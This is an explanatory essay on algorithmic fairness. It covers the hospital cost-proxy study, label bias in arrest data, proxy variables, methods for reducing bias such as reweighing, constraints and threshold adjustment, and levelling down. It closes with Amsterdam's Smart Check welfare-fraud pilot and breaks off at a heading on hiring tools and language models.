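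The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were at or above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

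The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, without using race, and its scores were well calibrated. In the top 5 percent of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as difficulty with transport or childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. Because equally sick Black patients received less care, accurate predictions of cost underestimated their needs.

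A check for demographic parity would also have been misleading, because it does not account for how much sicker the Black patients were. They made up 11.9 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those above the cut-off, which would have made the algorithm appear to favor them.

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the target variable. The results for patients in the top 3 percent of each model's scores were as follows.

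| What the model predicted | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of patients above the cut-off. The larger increase reported in the paper's abstract, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a different exercise, in which the researchers replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This measures the size of the gap, but a new target would not necessarily raise the share as much, because a model has to predict illnesses that the researchers could look up.

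Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, but their review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3 percent, and chance could easily explain the difference. The share was 29.2 percent in a simulation that enrolled the patients predicted to have the most illnesses.

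### What happened after the study

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, a later review by Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), concludes that choosing the target carefully can fix or prevent this kind of bias, at least in some circumstances.

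The new target probably has a milder version of the old fault, because a chronic illness usually enters a patient's record only after a doctor diagnoses it. Coots and colleagues make this point about diabetes. A model that predicts diagnoses could underestimate the risk in groups with less access to doctors, whereas blood tests given to everyone would reveal the undiagnosed cases.

Other researchers have asked how a hospital could have noticed the problem sooner. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the algorithm would have passed conventional validity checks, because cost is reliable and well measured. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) argues that comparing the scores with clinical records, separately for each group, would have exposed the problem before anyone used the software. Both seem right, since the second check uses information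 from outside the billing data. A small amount of that information may be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used only 1,024 patients to test a method for finding the least biased of the three targets, though the problem with cost was already well known by then.

A better algorithm can still leave most of the gap between two groups in place. *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* (2026) evaluated a new method for identifying medically frail adults in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The new method identified 42 percent of frail Black adults instead of 26 percent, and 53 percent of frail White adults instead of 39 percent. Both rates rose, but the gap between them narrowed only from 12.8 to 11.5 percentage points.

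### Arrests as a measure of crime

Courts have a harder version of this problem, because no test reveals undetected crimes. Risk scores such as COMPAS are meant to estimate whether a defendant will offend, but developers can check them only against arrests, charges or convictions, which also depend on what the police do. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite a Seattle study which found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same.

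More data can make a model worse at predicting offending if the model is built to predict arrests. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, half the people have an 80 percent chance of offending in any year and the rest have a 20 percent chance. Police catch half of all offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. Two people, one from each neighbourhood, had no arrests last year. A clean record is stronger evidence of low risk where the police catch more offenders, so the person in the first neighbourhood is slightly less likely to offend this year, at 44 percent against 47. But she is nearly twice as likely to be arrested, at 22 percent against 12. A model that predicts arrests will use her address to give her the higher score.

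Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derived a general condition from cases like this. Developers should leave out a feature if, once they account for the other features, it is correlated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The researchers illustrated the condition with 25,918 felony cases from an American county, but had to simulate who went on to offend. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of crime if they assumed that people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age with the same number of arrests, and worsened them if they assumed that such people offended considerably more. Developers cannot tell from arrest data alone which assumption is true.

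The dispute over COMPAS also depends on how much policing affects who is recorded as reoffending. The tool's defenders relied on the higher-risk label having about the same precision for both races, since 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of White defendants with that label were recorded as reoffending. If heavier policing accounted for one in ten of the recorded reoffenders among these Black defendants, the label's precision for them would fall to 57 percent, and it would overstate their risk relative to that of White defendants. Nobody knows the true share, which could be larger, smaller or zero. Some legal scholars, including Mayson, would rather use arrests for violent crime, which they think depend less on where the police patrol.

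### Three faults that need different remedies

Cost and arrests are examples of skewed measurement, where the error is larger for one group than for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who judges applicants' reliability from references. If former bosses call women unreliable for absences they would overlook in men, a model trained on those references will reproduce their prejudice. The employer needs a different measure, such as attendance records, because more references of the same kind would not help.

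Having too few examples of a group is a separate problem. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that three leading facial recognition tools worked less well on women and on people with darker skin, and worst on women with darker skin. They traced this to a shortage of such faces in the training data. The gap has since narrowed. Collecting more examples can help, but a representative sample may not be enough. If a group makes up 2 percent of the population, a representative sample of 10,000 people includes 200 of its members. An estimate of a rate near 50 percent will typically be off by about 3.5 percentage points for that group and 0.5 for everyone else. A developer who wants equal accuracy has to include more of the small group than its share of the population.

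Data can be unrepresentative even when it includes equal numbers of people from each group. Some researchers attributed part of the software's errors on women's faces to training on photographs of celebrities. Famous women wear more make-up than other women, so the software learned to treat make-up as a sign of being female.

Better measurement and more data do not help with societal bias, where accurate data describe an unjust world. Black Americans, for example, have less wealth and lower incomes on average than White Americans, partly because of past discrimination, and better records would only show these gaps more precisely.

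The same data can have more than one of these faults, depending on what they are used to measure. The hospital's billing data accurately recorded how much it spent on each patient, but that spending reflected an unjust world. When used to measure patients' need, the same data were skewed.

### Opposite assumptions about what lies behind the data

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the construct space, which is what a decision-maker wants to know about people, from the observed space, which is what it can observe about them. For example, a university may want to know how determined its applicants are but have only their answers to a questionnaire. The paper defines fairness as giving similar decisions to people who are close together in the construct space. This resembles the individual fairness of Dwork and colleagues,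 but it explicitly measures similarity by qualities that cannot be observed directly.

A decision-maker therefore has to make an assumption about how the two spaces differ. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that any two people are almost as far apart in the data as they are in reality. Another, "we're all equal", is that the true quality is distributed in nearly the same way in each group, so large differences between groups in the data come from how people were measured or treated.

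Suppose the lender approves 200 people in each group, including 100 people in B who score 0.2. If its records are accurate, this is unfair to the 100 people in A who have the same one in five chance of repaying but get no loan. But if 60 people in B would pay late but in full, as in the earlier example, 180 people in each group would eventually repay. The lender's original rule, which approves 200 people in A and 100 in B, then puts B at a disadvantage even though its members are just as reliable. Friedler and colleagues prove that treating similar files similarly guarantees fairness if the records are accurate, and that equalising the groups' results guarantees non-discrimination if the groups are equally reliable. Either approach can produce the wrong result if the other's assumption is true.

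Even if the lender equalized approval rates, it would still not know which 100 of the 200 people in B with a score of 0.2 deserve a loan. If it chose at random, about half of those it chose would repay, and it would turn away about 50 others who would also have repaid. A better record of late payments would help those people more than equal approval rates would.

"We're all equal" can also be a moral position. Someone may accept that the groups now differ but think a university should ignore differences that result from bad schools. The mathematics is the same as when the claim is factual, but defending the position requires different evidence, and no measurement of applicants' present abilities could refute it.

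The hospital data show that both assumptions can be false. Cost was a skewed measure of need, and the groups were not equally healthy. Black patients averaged 1.9 active chronic illnesses and White patients 1.2. Giving each group places in proportion to its size would have reduced the Black share of places from 17.7 percent to about 12 percent. The researchers could make progress without choosing an assumption because they had a better measure of health.

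### Using accurate records of past injustice

Hellman argues that a lender may still be open to moral objection when its records are accurate, because anyone dealing with a victim of injustice has a moral reason not to carry that injustice forward or extend it into another part of the victim's life. Suppose an applicant in B has low savings because employers refused to promote her on account of her race. A lender that refuses her because of those savings compounds the wrong, even if it correctly predicts that she would default. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, points out that this objection does not concern accuracy and that meeting it may require less accurate predictions.

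Hellman accepts that other reasons can outweigh this one, but it is hard to know how much this one should count. The lender would also need to know why each applicant's savings are low. And approving the loan could leave a victim of discrimination with a debt she cannot pay. The discrimination she faced seems a better reason to offer her a smaller loan, or to look harder for evidence that she can repay, than to ignore the risk.

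Benjamin Eidelson gives lenders a different reason to care, which is the harm done by patterned inequality, where wealth and status follow lines such as race. He argues that banks should consider whether their algorithms perpetuate it. The lender would ask how its decisions affect the gap between A and B, without having to trace anyone's misfortunes to a particular wrong.

Suppose an applicant in A is poor because a former employer cheated him out of his wages. Hellman's argument gives the lender a reason to take this into account, but Eidelson's gives it little or none, because refusing him does not widen the gap between the groups. Refusing a prosperous applicant in B who has never suffered discrimination does widen the gap, so Eidelson's argument gives the lender a reason to approve him, while Hellman's gives it little or none. Eidelson's argument could therefore favour people who least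 need help, and it explains poorly why a particular refused applicant has been wronged. It also gives a small lender little reason to change its decisions, since they hardly affect the overall pattern. It is more convincing as a reason for action by regulators or by a lender with millions of customers, while Hellman's better captures the complaint an individual could reasonably make to the bank.

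### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

A model without the protected attribute can still infer much of it from other features, and removing the attribute does not fix a faulty target. The hospital software was not given patients' race and still underestimated Black patients' needs.

Removing race from a model can also hide a fault in the data. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied predictions of bowel cancer among 77,836 American adults. A recorded family history of the disease raised the odds of cancer by 74 percent among White participants but made almost no difference among Black participants, probably because their records were worse. Black participants more often didn't know their family history, and fewer of them reported a relative with the disease even though they had higher rates of cancer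 themselves. A model without race gave the lack of a recorded family history the same weight for everyone, and so underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race raised the Black share of the half of participants with the higher predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 percent, but only slightly improved how well the model ranked people overall.

In other cases, leaving race out makes little difference. Coots and colleagues compared diabetes models with and without race and found that 94 percent of people would get the same screening advice from both. Most of the others were so close to the threshold that screening would do them little good or harm, and using race raised the estimated overall benefit by only 0.2 percent. Better measurement can also make race unnecessary. Older formulas for kidney function used race, and simply removing it made the estimates for Black patients too low. Researchers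 later replaced race with a second blood marker, cystatin C, and the estimates became roughly accurate for both Black and non-Black patients.

Removing features may even help when the predicted outcome is skewed. Using an artificial version of the hospital data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained one model to predict cost from all available features and another to predict it from current health alone, without past costs, race, sex or age. The second model found more patients with serious needs, and more Black patients, at every programme size they tried. Because they removed all the features together, the result does not show how much removing race contributed.

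### Whether a postcode stands in for race

If a lender may not use race, it presumably should not use a substitute, or proxy, for race either. But people disagree about what makes a feature a proxy. Suppose the lender's model has no data on race but uses applicants' postcodes, which predict repayment, in a city where Black and White people mostly live apart.

On the simplest account, a postcode is a proxy for race if the two are strongly correlated. An auditor can check this, but has to decide how strong the correlation must be, and whether the postcode must predict race or race must predict the postcode. For example, nearly all graduates of a women's college are women, but most women did not go to one. A model that gives lower scores to these graduates affects hardly any men, but it does not affect most women either. On this account, the same postcode system could be a proxy in a segregated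 city but not in a mixed one.

On another account, whether a feature is a proxy depends on where its predictive value comes from. Suppose 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B repay, wherever they live. A postcode where 80 percent of residents belong to A will have a repayment rate of 56 percent, and one where 80 percent belong to B will have a rate of 44 percent. The postcode then predicts repayment only because it indicates people's likely group, so it is a proxy. This account explains well why a ban on using race should extend to some other features. But real postcodes also reflect income and wealth, which affect repayment within each group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a postcode would therefore not count as a proxy for race on this account, which many people will find hard to accept.

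Hellman instead argues that a postcode is a proxy for race if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. Housing discrimination is part of the reason Black and White Americans live in different places. This account fits the common reaction to the case, but it may count too many features as proxies. Discrimination has also affected income, savings and credit records, and a lender that could use none of these would have little left to judge applicants by. The account seems more useful for finding features that need a justification than for listing forbidden ones.

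Some people would call the postcode a proxy only if the lender chose it to exclude Black applicants. By that definition, the postcode would not be a proxy if a training procedure picked it because it improved the predictions.

The lender can make some progress without settling the definition. If it defends the postcode as a guide to income, it can ask applicants for their income and check whether the postcode still improves the predictions. If the postcode no longer helps, the lender has no reason to keep it. If it still helps, the lender should find out what else it measures before using it to refuse anyone.

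## Methods for making outputs fairer

Dropping a postcode from the model may barely change how many people in A and B get loans. To close a gap directly, developers can change the data before training (pre-processing), add a fairness requirement to the training (in-processing), or adjust the decisions afterwards (post-processing). The methods below all require data on people's groups at some stage, even if the finished model doesn't use it.

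### Changing the data before training

Kamiran and Calders described a method called reweighing in 2012. It leaves every record as it is but makes some records count for more than others during training. Each past case gets the weight

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome).

The numerator is how common that kind of case would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is.

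Suppose the lender learns which of the 600 applicants would repay and trains its next model on them. Half are in A and half would repay, so if group membership and repayment were unrelated, 25 percent of applicants would be in A and repay. The actual share is 30 percent, so each applicant in A who would repay gets a weight of 0.25/0.30, or 0.83.

| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
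| Repayers in A | 180 | 0.83 | 150 |
| Defaulters in A | 120 | 1.25 | 150 |
| Repayers in B | 120 | 1.25 | 150 |
| Defaulters in B | 180 | 0.83 | 150 |

In the weighted data, half of each group repays. If the model can't use an applicant's group, the files that used to score 0.8 and 0.2 now score about 0.78 and 0.22, and with a threshold of 0.75 every decision stays the same. If the model can use group, the better files score 0.73 in A and 0.86 in B. The lender then refuses everyone in A and still approves 100 people in B, so the gap in approval rates goes from 33 percentage points in A's favour to 33 in B's. The new scores reflect the weighted data, which understates repayment in A and overstates it in B, so 0.75 is no longer the break-even point. A developer who reweights the data has to set the threshold again and check the results.

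Relabelling, also by Kamiran and Calders, alters the records themselves. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) says that the developer first trains an ordinary model and finds the cases closest to its decision boundary. The developer then changes enough of their recorded outcomes to remove the disparity, and trains a second model on the altered records. These would show some people in B who defaulted as having repaid, and some in A who repaid as having defaulted. The lender would need to keep an unaltered copy to test how well the new model predicts who actually repays.

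### Adding a constraint to the training

Agarwal and colleagues' own method finds the model that makes the fewest mistakes while keeping each group's approval rate close to the overall rate:

minimise P(D ≠ Y), subject to |P(D = 1 | G = g) − P(D = 1)| ≤ ε for every group g.

The developer chooses the tolerance ε. Similar constraints can express equal opportunity or equalized odds, but not predictive parity or calibration, because those criteria condition on the model's outputs.

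The method works with any training procedure that lets a developer set a separate penalty for each mistake. The program trains a model with ordinary penalties and checks which group's approval rate breaks the limit by the most. It then raises the penalty for approvals in a group that gets too many, or lowers it in a group that gets too few, and trains again. After many rounds, it keeps all the models and picks one at random for each decision.

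In the running example, suppose every mistake carries a penalty of 1, and the program adds δ to the penalty for each approval in A and subtracts δ for each approval in B. Approving someone in A who would repay with probability p then carries an average penalty of 1 − p + δ, while refusing her carries an average penalty of p. The model therefore approves people in A only if p is above (1 + δ)/2, and people in B only if p is above (1 − δ)/2. While δ is below 0.6, the model still approves everyone with a 0.8 probability of repaying and nobody with a 0.2 probability. Just above 0.6, it refuses everyone in A and approves everyone in B. Neither model gives equal approval rates, but using the original model for three quarters of the decisions and the new one for the rest approves an average of 150 people in each group.

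This mixture makes 180 wrong decisions instead of 120. Approving the 100 or the 200 highest-scoring people in each group would also make 180. Minimising mistakes alone therefore gives no basis for choosing between approving more people in B and refusing more people in A.

For lenders that do not want to pick a model at random for each applicant, Agarwal and colleagues suggest a grid search, which trains one model at each of a list of penalties for unfairness and chooses the best. In the running example, no single penalty above or below 0.6 gives equal approval rates. In the researchers' tests, the grid search sometimes missed the lowest disparities on the training data but did almost as well as the full method on new data. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard information sheets for such tools, includes a warning that two groups can differ by up to twice the tolerance, ε, because the method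 compares each group with the overall rate. A lender that promised a gap of at most 5 points would have to set ε at 2.5 points.

In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) recommend setting a tolerance for false negative rates and stating openly how much weight each kind of error is given. They argue that stating the weights makes the ethical choice visible. They also describe a simpler form of in-processing, which adds the difference between the groups' average scores to the quantity that training minimises.

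### Adjusting decisions after training

A lender that bought its model from another company may be unable to retrain it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to adjust the model's decisions using only each person's score and group, together with figures on how often people with each score repay.

To achieve equal opportunity, the lender sets each group's threshold so that the same share of borrowers who would repay is approved. Equalized odds is harder to achieve because both error rates have to match across groups. The lender can plot a curve for each group showing its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. If the curves don't cross at a useful point, the lender uses two thresholds in a group, approving everyone above the upper one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and deciding at random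 in between. Randomizing can lower accuracy for a well-predicted group but cannot raise it for a badly predicted one, so every group ends up with error rates that the worst-predicted group can match.

Hardt and colleagues compared threshold policies on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender that breaks even when 82 percent of borrowers don't default. The most profitable policy set a separate threshold for each of four racial groups. Using one threshold for everyone kept 99.3 percent of that profit, equal opportunity kept 92.8 percent, equalized odds 80.2 percent and demographic parity 69.8 percent. These percentages are probably a poor guide to the cost to a real bank, because "default" here meant falling 90 days behind on any account, which happened far more often than default on a particular new loan. The order is more informative, because equal opportunity let the lender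 keep using its better predictions for White applicants and equalized odds did not.

One argument for equal opportunity, which requires a lender to approve the same share of good borrowers in each group, is that it gives companies an incentive to collect better data. A lender that predicts badly for a small group has to approve more of its risky members to reach enough of the good ones, and better data would reduce the money it loses on bad loans. This works only if the lender responds by approving more people in that group. If it refuses good borrowers in the other group instead, those borrowers bear most of the harm.

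Post-processing also treats people with the same score differently. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) examines this conflict between group and individual fairness. Wu and colleagues describe another technique, which limits the different treatment to a band of uncertain scores. If the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, everyone in it from the disadvantaged group gets the favourable decision and everyone else in it gets the unfavourable one, so group membership alone determines the result within the band. Whether the law allows such different treatment is a separate question.

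### How the methods compare

Agarwal and colleagues tested these approaches on four datasets covering incomes, COMPAS defendants, law students' bar exams and Dutch occupations, each with 7,918 to 60,420 people. Reweighing achieved a good trade-off between accuracy and fairness but often left a substantial gap in approval rates. Relabelling was frequently less accurate and less fair than another method. Hardt and colleagues' adjustment left gaps too small to distinguish from zero, though it sometimes made more mistakes than necessary. The reductions method generally matched or outperformed the others.

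The inventors of the winning method ran this comparison, and they gave every method access to people's group membership when making decisions. Only the post-processing method requires this access, so a lender that cannot ask applicants about race may have to rule it out however well it performs. On most of the data, nearly every method reduced disparities a lot with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was the data on Dutch occupations.

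More recent theory suggests that the type of method matters less than this contest implies. Wilms and Heitz considered every possible decision rule that uses a given set of features and proved that the best trade-offs between a decision-maker's goals and group fairness come from applying a separate threshold for each group to people's probabilities of success. These trade-offs depend on the population, the value of the decisions to each side and the fairness measure, but not on whether developers intervene before, during or after training. In one of their examples, an in-processing method produced separate thresholds without access to the protected attribute. So a lender that chooses in-processing because separate thresholds look like discrimination may still end up using them, but less visibly.

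### Equality that helps nobody

The lender can equalise the two groups' true positive rates by raising group B's from 67 to 89 percent or by lowering group A's from 89 to 67 percent. To raise B's rate, it has to approve about 27 more of the group's good borrowers. Only one in five people who score 0.2 would repay, so the lender has to make about 133 more loans, of which about 107 default, and its profit of 60G becomes a loss of about 233G. To lower A's rate, it turns away 50 people who score 0.8, 40 of whom would have repaid. This costs the lender only 10G but gives nobody in B an extra loan. A lender required only to close the gap would therefore choose to lower A's rate.

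Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that such levelling down is common in work on algorithmic fairness. Most methods measure unfairness only as a gap between groups, and making the better-off group worse off closes the gap as effectively as helping the other group. In Hardt and colleagues' credit data, for example, equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for creditworthy people in every group.

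The harm of levelling down is clearest in medicine. If a screening program finds 90 percent of cancers in one group and 70 percent in another, a hospital could equalise the rates by ignoring some positive results in the first group. More people would die of cancer and nobody would benefit. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected and can damage solidarity between groups. They accept that some theories of equality could justify it, but think the justification rarely applies to the decisions people now automate.

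The levelling-down objection applies only where one group's loss doesn't help the other. If a lender can afford only 150 loans, a loan it withholds from someone in group A can go to someone in group B. Withholding the loan might still be unfair, but it wouldn't be levelling down.

Their remedy is to require a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. If a regulator required the lender to approve at least 70 percent of good borrowers in each group, the lender would already comply in A and would gain nothing by refusing people there. In B it would have to approve four more good borrowers, which would take 20 more loans and reduce its profit from 60G to 16G. It would lose money if the minimum were above about 71 percent. A minimum of 65 percent would require no change, although B's rate would still be 22 points below A's.

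So someone has to choose the number, and much depends on the choice. A minimum rate seems better than equal rates when the aim is to give more people a beneficial service, such as cancer screening. It is less obviously right for loans, because the extra people approved may end up worse off. If, as assumed earlier, a repaid loan is worth 3G to a borrower and a default costs her G, the 133 extra loans needed to match A's rate would leave borrowers in B about 27G worse off in total.

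### When more loans do harm

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies how fairness constraints affect a group's later credit scores. In its model, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it, while a refusal leaves it unchanged on average. A rule that approves more people in a disadvantaged group can therefore reduce the group's average score if enough of the new borrowers default.

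To see how, suppose repayment adds 75 points to a credit score and default subtracts 150. Lending to someone who repays with probability p then changes her score by an average of

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive only when p is above two thirds. Someone at 0.8 gains 30 points on average and someone at 0.2 loses 105. Under the original policy, the average in B rises by 10 points. If the lender makes the 133 extra loans, it falls by about 37. Good borrowers in both groups have equal chances of approval, and B is in a worse position the next time its members apply.

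The original policy also does harm, because the average in A rises by 20 points and the gap between the groups widens. Liu and colleagues see this kind of growing disparity as a sign of the harm done by denying people opportunities. They propose making more loans in the disadvantaged group than would maximise profit, while avoiding people who are unlikely to benefit. With these numbers, the lender would also approve applicants who score between 0.67 and 0.75. On average, an applicant at 0.7 would gain 7.5 points, and lending to her would cost the lender only 0.2G.

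A credit score is a narrow measure of a borrower's well-being. It would miss most of the benefit of a loan that raised the borrower's wages. A lender could use income or savings in the same calculation instead, but it would need to know how loans affect them, and it has little evidence about applicants it refused. Whichever measure is used, nobody can tell whether a fairness constraint helps a group without estimating how the extra decisions affect the people who receive them.

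### Looking for a better model

All these adjustments start from one model's scores, but the lender could have built many other models, and some may be equally accurate with smaller disparities. Suppose a second model uses applicants' rent payments in place of the default rate at their college. It approves 10 fewer good borrowers in A and 10 more in B, and the number of defaults stays at 60. Accuracy therefore stays at 80 percent and profit at 60G, but the true positive rates are now 83 percent in A and 75 percent in B, instead of 89 and 67. The lender has no business reason to prefer the first model. Switching to the second denies loans to ten people in A who would have repaid them, but unlike levelling down, it gives loans to ten more people in B who will repay them.

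In the United States, people who challenge a lender's model may argue that the lender should have found such an alternative. With Wilms and Heitz's method, they can calculate the smallest disparity that any rule could achieve at a given profit, and therefore how much improvement was possible. The method requires only a good estimate of how probabilities of success are distributed in each group.

For the original lender, the calculation would show no room for improvement, because any other rule based on the same scores earns less than 60G. The second model does better because it uses different information. A lender could therefore pass the test because it never collected rent records. A serious search would include data the lender could reasonably obtain as well as what it already has.

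### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city gave several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, which published an account of the project in June 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent tests for officials to run and received only totals. This required some trust, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results, but the reporters saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the figures.

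Dutch officials had good reason to be careful after the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, partly because of an algorithm. The cabinet resigned over the accusations in 2021. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that Amsterdam wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much assistance has to pay it back. The city also wanted fewer pointless investigations. Its investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong.

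The city's safeguards included a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 features, including assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. The city also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted its data protection officer and the firm Deloitte. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, when the model flagged a case, one employee would check whether it deserved investigation, another would investigate and a third would decide.

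The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, got the city to drop some features, including age. In March 2022 its members asked the city to abandon the experiment, but the city went ahead. They thought it threatened citizens' rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reproduces the MIT Technology Review article, quotes the project manager as saying there was "too much emotion in that group" for it ever to agree.

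The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in these data. Caseworkers had used their own judgment to decide which cases were "investigation-worthy", so the model could learn their prejudices. More than half of the training cases also had that label, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people.

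In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The comparison between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended heavily on the measure used.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
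| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city decided to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 percent more likely than women. The city also took the unusual step of checking its caseworkers, who instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

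Even when the chosen measure is equal across groups, innocent applicants in one group can be flagged more often than those in the other. The table implies that about 40 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 53 percent of the Dutch ones had nothing that needed investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 37 percent of the innocent non-Dutch applicants and 28 percent of the innocent Dutch ones.

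To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data much as in the lending example. Among people whose applications deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones, and did the reverse among people whose applications did not. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the two groups. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

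Other problems got worse after the reweighting. Lighthouse Reports found that the disparity for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than other people, widened, as did the gap in the last row of the table. Lighthouse Reports calls this unavoidable because reducing one kind of bias always increases another when base rates differ. That overstates the theorems, which rule out equality on every measure at once but not a more accurate model that narrows several gaps together. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had objected before the pilot that correcting for nationality would not protect migrant women, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods, and that nobody would easily notice if the model treated them badly.

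The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the register. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men.

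The model probably flagged too many people because it had learned from data in which most cases deserved investigation, which made its threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised it. The reversal is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of everyone, a 22 percent difference would mean about 88 women and 72 men, and chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. The correction may also have suited the earlier applicants but not the new ones. A developer who tunes weights until a gap disappears in one set of data has little assurance that it won't return in new data.

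The project team wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Stopping Smart Check was reasonable even without the evidence of bias, because the model failed at its purpose: it flagged more people for investigation but was no more reliable at finding errors. But the city then went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, argues that returning to them was also a decision. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

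Few organisations check their systems even this thoroughly. *From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026) reports a survey of 73 researchers who work on machine learning and public health in the Netherlands. Formal fairness assessment, correction and monitoring were rare, and about 70 percent of respondents had little or no access to training on the subject. The sample is small and not representative, but one would expect these researchers to be better prepared than most.

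Amsterdam's pilot supports the case for continued monitoring, since the model had passed its tests before the city used it on live applications. Jing Tian, a researcher interviewed in Livingston's *Q&A* (2026), compares fairness to cybersecurity, which companies have to manage continuously. She recommends checking the data, the model and the decision rules separately. In Amsterdam, separate checks would have distinguished the easily changed threshold from the caseworkers' labels, which were harder to change.

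In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts doubts that optimising a system afterwards can prevent discrimination whose causes lie elsewhere, and suggests putting more effort into preventing fraud. De Zwart asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. Such a model could also be biased and overlook some groups more than others. But the people it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary letter about benefits rather than a visit from an investigator.

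## What tests of hiring tools and language models find

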